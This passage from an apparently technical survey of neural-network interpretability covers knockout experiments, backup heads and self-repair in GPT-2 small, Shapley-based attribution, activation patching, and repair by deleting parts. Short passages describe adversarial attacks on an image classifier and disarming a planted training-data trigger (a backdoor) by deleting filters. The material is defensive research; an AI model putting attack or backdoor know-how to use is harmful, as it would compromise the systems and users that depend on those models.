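| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
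| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three heads that contribute most lowers the margin by only 0.28, and removing all the backup heads lowers it by only 0.30. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the drop predicted from the eleven single-lesion effects. Each group compensates for the loss of the other, much as the A parts do.

Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and it can make some tests reject a correct account of the model. Kadem and Zheng describe a common standard called comprehensiveness, under which removing the parts an explanation names as important should substantially degrade performance. An account that named only the three primary heads would fail this standard, although these heads supply most of the push toward the right name in the intact model.

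Gong and colleagues also computed how much each head's output directly favors the right name. In the intact model, the primaries add 2.52 to the margin, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads together subtract 0.77. With the primaries out, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups therefore replaced 1.11 of the primaries' 2.52, and the other heads replaced 1.17. By this measure, slightly more than half of the repair came from the other heads, although Gong and colleagues attribute it to the eight backups. Some of the other heads' share came from heads that normally lower the margin and now lowered it less.

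This may be why even the eleven heads are not a cut set. Knocking them all out leaves a margin of about 1.27, and the model still ranks the right name first 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation is Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups. The researcher supplies a set K of parts, here the three primary heads, and the method ranks the other heads by how much more they matter once K is out. It has four steps:

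1. Run the model intact, and run it again with K out.
2. For each other head u, run the model with only u out, and then with K and u both out.
3. Measure how far the loss of u moved the model's output when K was intact, and how far it moved the output when K was out.
4. Subtract the first size from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

For 141 candidate heads, this takes 284 runs over the prompts. Removing u changes the model's raw score for every possible next token. The size of a move in step 3 is the variance of these changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. If every token's score shifts by the same amount, the predictions don't change and the variance is 0.

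The subtraction removes whatever importance a head already had. If we use the plain outcome in the six-part network and set K to {A1, A2}, A3's effect grows from 0 to 6. B1's effect is 4 in both states, so its growth is 0. The published score squares the changes, so a head whose harmful effect grew would rank as high as one whose helpful effect grew by the same amount.

Gong and colleagues prove that scores computed from the intact network, one part at a time, can miss a backup completely. Their proof constructs a network with a primary path, a backup b and an irrelevant part n. Let q be 1 if the primary path is intact and 0 if it is out, and let a be the activity of b, which is 1 unless someone knocks b out. The network's push toward the right answer is

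q + (1 − q)a.

With the primary path intact, q is 1, so the push is 1 whatever a is. Knocking out b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a, 1 − q, is 0. Part n isn't in the formula, so its knockout effect and gradient are also 0, and we can give it the same activity as b. Any score based only on a part's activity, gradient and single-knockout effect is then the same for b and n. With the primary path knocked out, the push equals a. Knocking out b now lowers the push from 1 to 0, while knocking out n still does nothing.

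The theorem doesn't cover every score computed without a conditional knockout. Gong and colleagues ranked the backups almost as well without one, by how closely each head's activity in the intact model rises and falls with that of the primaries. The theorem doesn't apply to Shapley and Banzhaf values either, because they include contexts in which the primary path is knocked out. In the network from the proof, both rules give b a value of 1/2 and n a value of 0. Gong and colleagues didn't compare their method with either rule. A Shapley estimate from 1,000 random orders of 144 heads would take about 144,000 runs, and its scores wouldn't show which parts a backup stands in for.

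### How well the method finds backups

The main test was whether the eight known backup heads rank above the other 133 candidates. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so random ranking would give 0.5.

| Method | Chance that a backup ranks higher |
|---|---|
| Single-lesion effect | 0.603 |
| Best gradient score from the intact model | 0.665 |
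| Effect with the primaries out, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the two states. The gradient score reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues computed it in both states and took the difference. The kind of knockout mattered much less. Conditional co-ablation scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across zeroing, averages, resampled values and random noise.

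The labels are somewhat biased toward the method, because the backups were first identified partly by removing the primary heads and observing the effects. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model's attention patterns, copying behavior and direct contributions. It contains five heads, three from the original eight. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list and single lesions scored 0.444, so the advantage doesn't depend on the original labels.

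The main requirement is knowing K in advance. To test how much this matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real primaries in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. With these sets as K, the score for finding the backups fell to about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct K lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.74. In GPT-2 small, a single primary head as K was enough to reach 0.94, but an incomplete K may not be enough in other networks. In the six-part network, setting K to {A1} reveals nothing because A2 and A3 still compensate for each other.

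Ranking backups well also doesn't guarantee that knocking out the top-ranked heads will remove the behavior. Only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads, and when the primaries and those top eight were knocked out together, the model was still right 78 percent of the time. A researcher could add the top heads to K and repeat the procedure until the behavior disappears, which would be closer to a search for a cut set. They would still have to confirm the result with a joint knockout.

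Evidence beyond this one task is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, using four sets of primary heads with three kinds of prompt each. They measured how much repair each head carried by fixing it at its normal output so that it couldn't respond to the knockout. The scores agreed in direction with the measured repair in eleven tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

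They also tested eight other language models on repeating a sequence. In each model they removed the four heads most involved in copying, plus ten more chosen by the score being tested. The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models. But averaged over model families, the best gradient score from the intact model did slightly more damage, at 6.9 times that of random heads compared with 6.7 for conditional co-ablation. Knowing K was therefore a large advantage for finding GPT-2 small's backups but not, on average, for stopping the copying in these models.

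### Removing a whole community of heads

The copying behavior in those tests depends on induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for the heads that support copying without supplying a set K or running any knockouts first. For every pair of heads, he computed from the weights alone how well the directions the earlier head writes to in the residual stream match the directions the later head reads from. He linked the pairs with unusually strong matches and used a standard algorithm to divide the linked heads into groups. In GPT-2 small, this produced five groups, one of which had 30 heads and contained all five known induction heads.

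Wang then tested this community with prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Only copying can predict the second half, so the drop in loss from the first half to the second measures induction. He knocked heads out by fixing their outputs at their average values. Knocking out the whole community eliminated 94.7 percent of the drop, compared with a median of 1.9 percent for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and 60.8 percent for the five induction heads alone.

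The other 25 heads therefore account for about a third of the effect, although Wang describes them as nearly inert individually. Backup heads also look nearly inert when knocked out one at a time. The result also shows that grouping heads by their connections can supply a candidate set to knock out together, which per-part scores do not.

The community is close to a cut set for induction, but many of its 30 heads may be unnecessary. Putting them back one at a time would show which. The community also contains two of the three primary name-movers, so removing it affects heads involved in another behavior.

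### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true minimal cut sets of a trained language model, so these experiments can't show how often a method picks exactly the right parts. A simulation can, because the experimenter decides which parts matter. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) used real brain injuries from 581 stroke patients. They divided the cortex into 41 regions, chose one or two as the source of an invented ability, and calculated how well each patient would perform. They then tested whether four methods could recover the chosen regions from the injuries and performance scores.

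Two methods treat the regions one at a time. One correlates the damage to a region with performance, and the other compares patients with and without damage there. The other two consider all regions together. One estimates Shapley values, as the earlier stroke studies did, and the other measures how much worse a predictor of performance gets without data on a region. The table gives the percentage of regions that each method classified correctly as involved or not involved.

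| Invented ability | Correlation | Damaged against undamaged | Shapley value | Loss of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, all-or-nothing damage | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two regions is enough, all-or-nothing | 39 | 47 | 93 | 98 |
| Needs both regions, all-or-nothing | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| One region, graded damage | 29 | 46 | 95 | 96 |
| Average of two regions, graded | 19 | 33 | 64 | 52 |
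| Product of two regions, graded | 19 | 33 | 59 | 53 |

The one-at-a-time methods do badly on stroke data even when only one region matters. Strokes tend to damage neighboring regions together, so the important region's neighbors also appear to matter. This doesn't count against the single-lesion effect in artificial networks, because an experimenter who can knock out exactly one region would find the right one.

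With graded damage to two regions, the Shapley method always found both true regions but also gave some credit to many others. For abilities that depended on the average of two regions, it correctly ruled out only 62 percent of the uninvolved regions, leaving about 15 false positives per test. Together these got 19 percent of the credit, so most of their scores were small. The average is also a poor model of backups, although Zavaglia and colleagues call it redundant. Each region adds half of its own intactness whatever the state of the other, so neither compensates for damage to the other.

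The reported accuracies of both joint methods are probably somewhat too high, because Zavaglia and colleagues trained several versions of each model and reported the most accurate. A clinician couldn't pick that version without already knowing the answer.

Even a perfect result in this test doesn't show which regions must be lesioned to end an ability. When an ability depends on two regions, each has Shapley and Banzhaf values of 1/2, whether either region is enough or both are needed. Ending the ability takes two lesions in the first case and one in the second. Single-lesion effects distinguish the cases, since lesioning either region alone has an effect of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A researcher can use Shapley or Banzhaf values to shortlist the parts involved, but then needs knockouts to learn which combinations end the behavior.

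### Sparing the other behaviors

Knocking out every part of a network removes any behavior, so a cut set localizes a behavior only if the network's other abilities survive the knockout. The effect on other abilities can also be a reason to prefer one cut set over another of the same size. If B1 also supported a third behavior, {B1} and {B2} would still both be minimal cut sets for the behavior worth 4 points, but B2 would be the better part to remove.

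Gong and colleagues measured both sides of this tradeoff. They knocked out each choice of eight heads together with the three primaries, then measured accuracy on the name task and how much the model's predictions changed on unrelated text. They measured that change by KL divergence, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same.

| Heads removed with the three primaries | Accuracy on the name task | Change on unrelated text |
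|---|---|---|
| The eight known backups | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Next eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Top eight by the best intact-model gradient score | 0.18 | 0.47 |

None of these sets removes the behavior without damaging the rest of the model. Eight random heads caused a change of 0.24 on unrelated text, and the two sets that most damaged the name task caused larger changes. Choosing the set that hurts the task most would therefore favor the less specific sets.

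An accuracy of 0.18 doesn't mean the behavior was cleanly removed either. A model that could no longer distinguish the right name from the wrong one would be correct about half the time. This one usually picks the wrong name, so it must still be using some information that separates the two.

Wang's second experiment shows that measuring only the target behavior can be misleading. He identified two directions in the residual stream that he expected to carry information about position, and deleted them at every layer. This destroyed 82 to 96 percent of induction in six models. In GPT-2 small, it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which multiplies perplexity by about five. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss rose by 9.7. Guessing uniformly among some 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8, so little of Pythia's language ability was left. Deleting two random directions had almost no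 effect on induction or on ordinary text. The chosen directions therefore matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter specifically for induction.

However, general damage to a model doesn't always eliminate induction. In a larger Pythia model, deleting the two most active coordinates of the residual stream raised the loss by 8.4 but removed only 36.5 percent of induction.

A set found for one behavior therefore needs a stricter test than a comparison with random parts. This means knocking out the set and measuring several other behaviors, then knocking out the sets found for those behaviors and measuring the first. Li and Subramani's neurons passed this test, but their heads and MLP blocks failed. If a set passes, knocking it out stops the behavior, but it isn't necessarily a good place to edit the weights or to make a classifier forget a class.

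The result also depends on which behaviors the researcher compares. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording disabled every transistor of a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors seemed specific to particular games, because disabling them stopped only those games. Jonas and Kording called this conclusion "grossly misleading", since each transistor carries out a simple operation that isn't specific to any game.

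## Repairing a network by restoring, deleting or editing parts

An engineer can repair a network that does something wrong by switching a missing part back on, deleting a harmful part, or changing the weights inside a part and leaving it running. Knockout experiments measure the effects of the first two repairs exactly, as long as the other parts are in the state they will have during the repair. They don't measure the effect of the third, because it depends on what the part could do with different weights, and a knockout only shows what the part does with its current ones.

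### Restoring a missing part

Suppose some parts have failed and only the parts in S still work. Restoring part i changes the outcome by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

which is the contribution of part i in the context of the damaged network. If m parts have failed, m + 1 runs give the exact gain from restoring each of them: one run of the damaged network, and one run with each failed part restored.

Suppose only B1 and H still work in the six-part network, so the outcome is −2. The engineer has time to restore one part.

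| Part restored | Actual gain | Leave-one-in effect | Single-lesion effect | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| B2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Restoring A1 is the better repair. The leave-one-in effect is correct for A1, because the other two A parts are missing from both the damaged network and the empty one. It is wrong for B2, because B2's partner B1 survived the damage but is absent from the empty network. The single-lesion effect is correct for B2 but not for A1. The two parts have equal Shapley values, and Banzhaf values favor B2, the worse repair.

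The gain from restoring a part equals its leave-one-in effect if every other part has failed, and its single-lesion effect if no other part has failed. Most damage lies between these extremes, so the engineer has to measure the gain in the damaged network.

Restoring one part also changes the gain from restoring the next. Once A1 is back, restoring A2 adds nothing. Testing one part at a time can also miss a repair. If only B1 and B2 have failed, restoring either one alone leaves the outcome at 4, but restoring both brings it back to 8. Testing every pair of failed parts would find this repair, but ten failed parts make 45 pairs.

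### Activation patching

A trained language model rarely has missing parts, so researchers create a temporary failure by changing the input. They run the model on a clean input, where it shows the behavior, and on a corrupted input, which alters the detail the behavior depends on. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt saying that a war lasted from 1950 to "19", which the model should complete with a number above 50. In the corrupted prompt the war starts in 1901, so the prompt no longer favors numbers above 50.

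Activation patching copies one internal value from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behavior returns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, divides the recovery by the gap between the two runs:

(patched outcome − corrupted outcome) / (clean outcome − corrupted outcome).

A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and a score of 1 means it restored the whole difference. Researchers call this direction denoising. Noising does the reverse, copying a corrupted value into the clean run and measuring how much of the behavior is lost. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models (models that score a chatbot's answers), treats denoising as a test of which components are sufficient and noising as a test of which are necessary. The library uses noising by default.

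Haider and colleagues use a set-up that covers both noising and denoising. Each part has a switch that passes on the part's clean value at 1 and its corrupted value at 0. If a part counts as intact when it passes on its clean value, v(S) is the outcome when the parts in S are clean and the rest are corrupted. Noising one part measures v(N) − v(N \ {i}), the single-lesion effect with the corrupted value as the replacement. Denoising one part is close to measuring v({i}) − v(∅), the leave-one-in effect.

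The match is exact for noising but only approximate for denoising. In a leave-one-in experiment, the other parts are removed, so they can't respond to the restored part. In a denoising experiment, the other parts keep running on the corrupted input, so a later head may use the restored value and pass the information on. The two experiments are the same only if the researcher also holds every other part at its corrupted value. Denoising therefore usually gives higher scores than leave-one-in to early parts that act through later ones.

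If we ignore such reactions, denoising an A part of the six-part network recovers 6 of the 8 points between the clean and corrupted outcomes, and denoising a B part recovers nothing. Noising an A part loses nothing, and noising a B part loses 4 points. A researcher who runs only one of the two tests therefore misses some of the useful parts. The denoising scores also add up to 16, twice the 8-point gap. Neither test finds anything in the majority network from the second section.

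*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simplified model of one transformer block. In the model, several carriers hold the information that separates one input from another. Carrier i has strength αᵢ, which depends on the input, and a weight βᵢ that turns this strength into a push on the output. Patching in the carrier's value from input x_A while the model processes input x_B changes the push by

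βᵢ × [αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)],

while ablating the carrier on x_B removes βᵢ × αᵢ(x_B). Neither quantity limits the size of the other. If several carriers can each flip the output alone, patching any one of them flips it, although the model may not need that carrier at all. The paper notes that someone with only one of the two tests would see an anomaly, either a recovery that overshoots or a component that looks dispensable.

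By these formulas, patching and ablation can also disagree because they use different replacement values, even without redundancy. Suppose a carrier with a weight of 1 has a strength of 10 on x_A and 9 on x_B. Patching it with the value from the other input changes the push by 1, while setting it to zero removes 9, even if it is the only carrier. Comparing denoising with zero ablation therefore changes both the state of the other parts and the replacement value. Comparing denoising with noising changes only the state of the other parts, provided that both use the same pair of inputs.

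### Studies that patch in both directions

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) applies both tests to a model that processes galaxy images together with photometry (brightness data). In the corrupted run, each galaxy keeps its own photometry but gets another galaxy's image data. This lowers the R² of the predictions from 0.931 to −0.127, which is worse than predicting the average every time. The study then replaces the activations of one block (layer) at a time with those from the other run. For block 1, the share of the gap lost by noising equals the share recovered by denoising. For later blocks, the two shares differ, so those blocks' contribution depends on what the rest of the model is processing.

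Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used both tests to select attention heads in five language models. Each prompt contained a record with a website and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of the two. The control prompt contained the same record but asked for the website's category. For each head, they measured how much the right answer's score fell when they replaced the head's value with its value from the control prompt, and how much that score rose in the control prompt when they inserted the head's value from the retrieval prompt. They added the two numbers, kept heads whose knockout hurt retrieval more than it hurt three other tasks, and selected the 20 with the highest totals.

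Their procedure can still miss redundant heads. Kadir and colleagues first knocked out every head separately and ran the patching tests only on the 50 heads with the largest effects. Qwen3-8B, one of the models, has 1,152 heads. A head like A1, which has no effect when knocked out alone, would not reach the denoising test that could detect it. Adding the two numbers also hides which kind of part a head is. In the six-part network, the sum is 6 for an A part and 4 for a B part, though an engineer would treat the two kinds differently.

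As a check, a second search knocks out heads one after another without restoring them, each time choosing the head whose loss does the most further damage. This can detect a head that matters only once its backup is gone, though this search also starts from a list of 30 heads ranked by separate knockouts. It stops at ten heads, and only three to five of those in each model were also found by the first search, so many of the heads that one search ranks as most responsible are absent from the other. Even so, knocking out either set did about equal damage.

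Tests of whole sets avoid some of these problems. Kadir and colleagues also patched a filtered group of heads together, one to nine per model. In all five models, the group restored more of the answer than a random group of the same size. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies a stricter test to a protein model, zeroing every component outside a chosen set and checking whether the behavior survives. This measures v(S) directly instead of inferring it from scores for single parts.

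A successful patch also doesn't show where the failure began. *Refit the Probe* (2026) patches one clean internal state into models that track whether a count is odd or even, or whether brackets match. Patching the next-to-last layer at the answer position recovers 97.5 percent of the gap on the first task and 98.4 percent on the second. Patching the last layer recovers all of it, because no computation follows. By that depth the state already contains most of the answer, so restoring it works wherever the error arose. The paper therefore calls the state nearly sufficient and treats its necessity as a separate question.

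*Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes a signal's source from the places where the signal takes effect while the model runs. Activation patching finds the places where it takes effect, including those that only route or collect it, and the source may be elsewhere. Patching also can't be deployed as a repair, because the clean value comes from a run on the correct input, and anyone who had that input could use it directly. Denoising can suggest where to intervene, but the intervention itself has to be a deletion or an edit.

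### Deleting a harmful part

A part is harmful in a given context if its contribution there is negative. As in pruning, an engineer deleting one part from an otherwise intact network needs only its single-lesion effect, and the gain is that effect with its sign reversed. In Fakhar and Hilgetag's game-playing network, the part to delete would have been neuron 4 or −5, even though neuron −4 was the harmful one on average.

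Lesioning one part at a time is not enough when harmful parts interact. Suppose two parts together lower a network's score by 3 points. Either part alone might do the full damage, or the damage might occur only when both are intact.

| How the harm arises | Single-lesion effect of each | Shapley or Banzhaf value of each | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either part is enough | 0 | −1.5 | Delete both |
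| Both parts are needed | −3 | −1.5 | Delete one |

In the first version, single lesions miss the problem, and rescoring after each deletion doesn't help because no first deletion looks worthwhile. The negative averages reveal the problem, but they are identical in the two versions, so they don't show whether to delete one part or two. A single run with a joint knockout does show this. Averages are therefore useful for finding candidates, as they were for cut sets, but the decision to delete should be based on the measured effect of the deletion.

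A part that helps in the intact network and interferes only when many others are missing may still have a negative Shapley value, which is an average over both situations. Deleting that part would make the intact network worse.

### Repairs with Shapley values

Ghorbani and Zou tested repair by deletion on a classifier trained to label faces as male or female. It was 98.0 percent accurate on photographs like its training data, but much less accurate on Black women. They defined v as accuracy on a second collection of faces, in which Black and white women and men were equally represented, and deleted the filters with the most negative Shapley values. Accuracy on Black women rose from 54.7 to 81.9 percent, average accuracy on the second collection rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent, and accuracy on the original photographs dropped only a little. Because they used the same collection to choose the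 filters and measure the gain, the improvement on other faces could be smaller.

In a second experiment, Ghorbani and Zou ran adversarial attacks on Inception-v3, changing images imperceptibly so that the network mislabeled them. They defined v as the attacker's success rate minus accuracy on clean images, so a high score marked a filter that the attack exploited. Deleting the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attacker's success rate from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent and accuracy on clean images from 74 to 67 percent.

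They don't present this as a defense against an attacker who knows about the repair, since such an attacker can design a new attack that works on the modified network. Attacks built on other networks became 37 percent less successful on average. The filters that mattered for the attack were mostly different from the ones that mattered for ordinary accuracy, since the two sets of Shapley values had a rank correlation of only 0.3. Scoring the filters for accuracy alone would therefore have given little indication of which ones to delete.

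In both repairs, Ghorbani and Zou compared Shapley values with neuron conductance, a gradient-based score. The conductance repair raised average accuracy on the balanced faces to only 88.7 percent and deleted 105 filters, many more than the Shapley repair. Against the attack, conductance needed 20 filters instead of 16 for the same reduction, and accuracy on clean images fell to 53.2 percent. Ghorbani and Zou did not test single-lesion effects in either repair, so the experiments favor Shapley values over a gradient score but do not show whether averaging over contexts was necessary. Their estimates also stop each random order early, so the contexts they average over are fairly close to the state of a network after a small repair.

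They did compare Shapley values with single-lesion effects when they made the network lose one class at a time, and this is the earlier comparison in which Shapley values did better. The experiment resembles the search for cut sets. Here v was recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly. They set aside the fifth of the filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then deleted the filters with the highest class scores. Deleting 40 filters made the network much worse at recognizing the class and left its overall performance intact. On carousels, recall with Shapley values was 20 percent after 10 deletions and 8 percent after 20, compared with 64 and 40 percent with conductance.

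### Repairs with regression scores

Shah and colleagues ran a broader set of deletion experiments with a method they call COAR-Edit. It uses scores from their regression on random knockouts, and these scores are close to weighted Banzhaf values at a keep-probability of 0.9 to 0.97. Each score estimates how much a part adds to the logit margin for a given image.

The engineer supplies a few target images, on which the network should change, and a few reference images, on which it should not. Let μ_T and μ_R be a part's average scores on the two groups, σ_T² and σ_R² the variances of its scores, and n_T and n_R the numbers of images. The method ranks parts by

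τ = (μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T²/n_T + σ_R²/n_R),

the usual statistic for testing whether two averages differ. To improve the network on the target images, the engineer deletes the k parts with the most negative τ. To make it worse on them, the engineer deletes the k parts with the most positive τ. Tests on separate images determine k. The reference group is what distinguishes this from deleting the most harmful or most useful parts, because a part that helps or hurts equally everywhere gets a τ near 0.

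| Repair | Parts deleted | Accuracy on the target images | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a trigger planted in the training data | 25 of 2,306 | 37 to 84 percent | At most 1 point on images without the trigger |
| Help the worst group in a set of bird pictures | 210 of 22,720 | 64 to 83 percent | No loss of average accuracy |
| Help the worst group in a set of celebrity faces | 26 of 22,720 | 47 to 85 percent | Overall accuracy 5 percent lower |
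| Ignore misleading text placed on images | 300 of 82,944 | 51 to 89 percent | No loss on images without the text |
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66 to 20 percent | No loss of overall accuracy |

The trigger was a small blue square that Shah and colleagues had added to half of the airplane pictures in the training set. The trained network tended to label any picture with the square as an airplane. To find the 25 filters, they used ten pairs of images, identical except for the square. After they deleted the filters, the correlation between the network's outputs on such pairs also rose from 0.41 to 0.92. An engineer has to know the trigger to make these pairs, so the method can disarm a known backdoor but can't discover a hidden one.

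Ordinary training had produced classifiers that did well on average but poorly on rare combinations. The two worst groups were waterbirds photographed on land and blond men. The repairs used at most 20 training images from each group, but the engineer also needs a validation set with labeled groups to decide how many filters to delete. After its repair, the face classifier lost some overall accuracy, but its accuracy averaged over the groups rose from 84 to 90 percent.

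The repairs sometimes also worked on kinds of images that were not used to choose the parts. Shah and colleagues chose the 300 weight rows using images with digitally pasted text, and deleting those rows raised accuracy on photographs with real misleading text from 54 to 86 percent. The network that had forgotten chain-link fences also did worse on sketches of them.

Very small edits could correct single mistakes. Deleting three filters corrected one classifier's label for a picture from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues then repeated this for every image that the classifier got wrong in a standard test set, using a separate edit for each, and the median loss of accuracy was at most 0.2 percentage points. These edits don't combine into one corrected classifier, because each edit starts from the original network.

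The network still labels 20 percent of fence pictures correctly, down from 66 percent, so the eight filters are not a cut set for the class. The experiment also does not test whether a little retraining would quickly restore the deleted ability.

Shah and colleagues used only their own scores to guide the five edits. They compared those scores with single-lesion effects for predicting random knockouts, but not for guiding repairs. That comparison would have been feasible, since single lesions take 22,721 runs on a network with 22,720 filters. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 random knockouts to compute their scores and found that a fifth as many still gave useful ones. The experiments therefore show that deletion can repair a network, but not that the regression scores choose better deletions than other rules would. Shah and colleagues say that deletion is probably not the most effective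 way to edit a model, and that they used it to test whether their scores were of practical use.

### Why knockouts don't measure edits

Editing a part in place changes its weights so that it computes something new. A function of which parts are intact and which are knocked out covers only the 2ⁿ states produced by switching the n existing parts on and off, and the edited network is not one of them.

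Suppose all three A parts of the six-part network have failed, leaving an outcome of 2, and that retraining could make H supply the missing 6 points instead of subtracting 2. Editing H would then raise the outcome to 10, more than the undamaged network reached. But H scores −2 under all four rules and in every context, so each rule ranks it as the part to delete.

Knockouts do give a lower limit on what an edit can achieve. Let Eᵢ be the largest improvement that any allowed edit to part i can produce. If the allowed edits include leaving the part alone and fixing its output at the knockout value, then

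Eᵢ ≥ max(0, −single-lesion effect of i),

because the engineer could always choose one of those two. In the intact network, this gives at least 2 for H and at least 0 for every other part. The on-off measurements place no upper limit on Eᵢ.

The attribution rules still apply if the engineer already has the new weights. *Weight Patching* proposes patching weights between two models, rather than activations, to find where a signal originates. Suppose one version of a model has an ability that the other lacks. We can call a part intact if it has the weights from the able version, and define v(S) as the outcome when only the parts in S have those weights. To transplant one part into the model that lacks the ability, the engineer needs that part's leave-one-in effect in this game. The rules have a gap when nobody has the right weights yet and training has to search for them.

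### Localization and editing

Causal tracing, a form of denoising, locates a fact in a network by scrambling the words that name the fact's subject, restoring one internal state at a time, and measuring how much of the correct answer returns. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that this location barely predicts where an edit to the fact will succeed, as Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Latents to Wires*.

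This is less surprising because the two measurements test different things. Tracing finds states that carry the fact when the model answers a question. An edit succeeds if new weights at some location can change the answer without disturbing much else. All the layers of a transformer write to the same residual stream, so an edit at a layer that never carried the old fact can still add the new one before the model answers.

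Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the edited place is responsible for the behavior. They worked with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. An earlier method had made the model's answers more truthful by selecting the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers and adding a fixed vector to each head's output.

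Wang and Veitch first repeated the method 16 times, each time on 16 randomly chosen heads. The selected heads did far better, and luck alone would produce such a difference about once in 60 million tries. Truthfulness therefore seemed to be located in the selected heads.

They then replaced the fixed vector with an edit trained to raise the probability of true answers and lower that of false ones. The training could make changes only through the chosen heads. For comparison, they used the same procedure to change the output weights of the attention layers throughout the model. They rated each version by multiplying its truthfulness by its informativeness, so that a model could not score well by refusing to answer. The trained edit at the 16 selected heads did about as well as training throughout the model, and in many cases the trained edit at 16 random heads did too.

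Editing just one head matched the effect of aligning the whole model for five of 24 heads drawn at random, and none of the five had been good at distinguishing true from false answers. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the behavior is located in the edited part.

Their result concerns one model and one behavior. The selected heads came from a classifier trained on head outputs, not from knockouts, so the result doesn't directly test any of the four attribution rules. Nineteen of the 24 single heads did not match the whole model, so location still affects how well an edit works. The edits were also not fully local, because in Wang and Veitch's formula an edit writes through the chosen head alone, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in that layer. An edit whose strength depended only on the chosen head's output might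 have done worse.

The result still suggests that a comparison with random locations is informative only if those locations get an edit of the same quality. The editing method in the first experiment favored the selected heads because it calculated the vectors from the same differences in head outputs used to select those heads. Having several equally good locations helps an engineer who only wants the repair to work, since editing some of them will do less damage to other abilities.

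Shah and colleagues view localization more favorably, citing their own deletions as support. Jin and colleagues, replying to the 2023 finding, argue that the components to edit are the ones that produce a behavior when the model runs. But both groups edit by switching parts off, and a knockout is the right measurement for that kind of edit. Their results are therefore compatible with tracing failing to guide edits that rewrite weights.

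Newer work tries to close the gap by studying the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that finding a meaningful pattern in a model's activations doesn't directly reveal which weights create or use it. They divide a weight matrix W into many components of the form u vᵀ, where v is the direction in the activations that the component reads and u is the direction it writes. They train the components so that each is active together with one recognizable feature of the activations, and so that the active components together reproduce the output of W. An engineer can then inspect or change a component whose input and output are known, instead of retraining a whole head and hoping that the change is specific.

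Cao and colleagues applied the method to weight matrices in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. In GPT-2 small, they recovered components that match known steps of the name task, including finding the repeated name and copying the other one. But they define a weight component's effect on a feature as the change in the feature when only that component is set to zero. This single-lesion measure can miss components that back each other up, so an engineer who edits one component would have to check that another doesn't preserve the old behavior.

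## Predicting the effect of several knockouts at once

An engineer who suspects that a second component preserves what the first one did needs to know their joint effect, the loss from knocking out several parts together. A single run measures this loss exactly for one particular set of parts. Prediction is useful when there are too many sets to run, such as when comparing thousands of ways to delete 40 heads. The prediction that takes the least compute is the sum of the scores the researcher already has for the parts in the set.

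### Adding up the scores

The table compares these sums with the true losses for three sets of parts in the six-part network.

| Parts knocked out | True loss | Single-lesion sum | Leave-one-in sum | Shapley sum | Banzhaf sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 and A3 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B1 and B2 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A1 and A2 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Adding up single-lesion effects omits the 6 points lost when all three A parts are removed. It also includes the B pair's 4 points twice, since removing either B part already loses all 4. Adding up leave-one-in effects includes the A parts' 6 points three times and omits the B pair's 4 points.

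The Shapley sums are exact in the first two rows because the A parts and the B parts are each a whole group that doesn't interact with the rest of the network. For such a group G, the outcome is the sum of one term that depends only on the parts in G and another that depends only on the remaining parts. Members of G have no effect on the second term, so by additivity their Shapley values come entirely from the first. The outside parts have no effect on the first term, so by efficiency the values of G's members add up to what G adds to the outcome. Because G doesn't interact with the other parts, knocking it out removes that same amount whatever state they are in.

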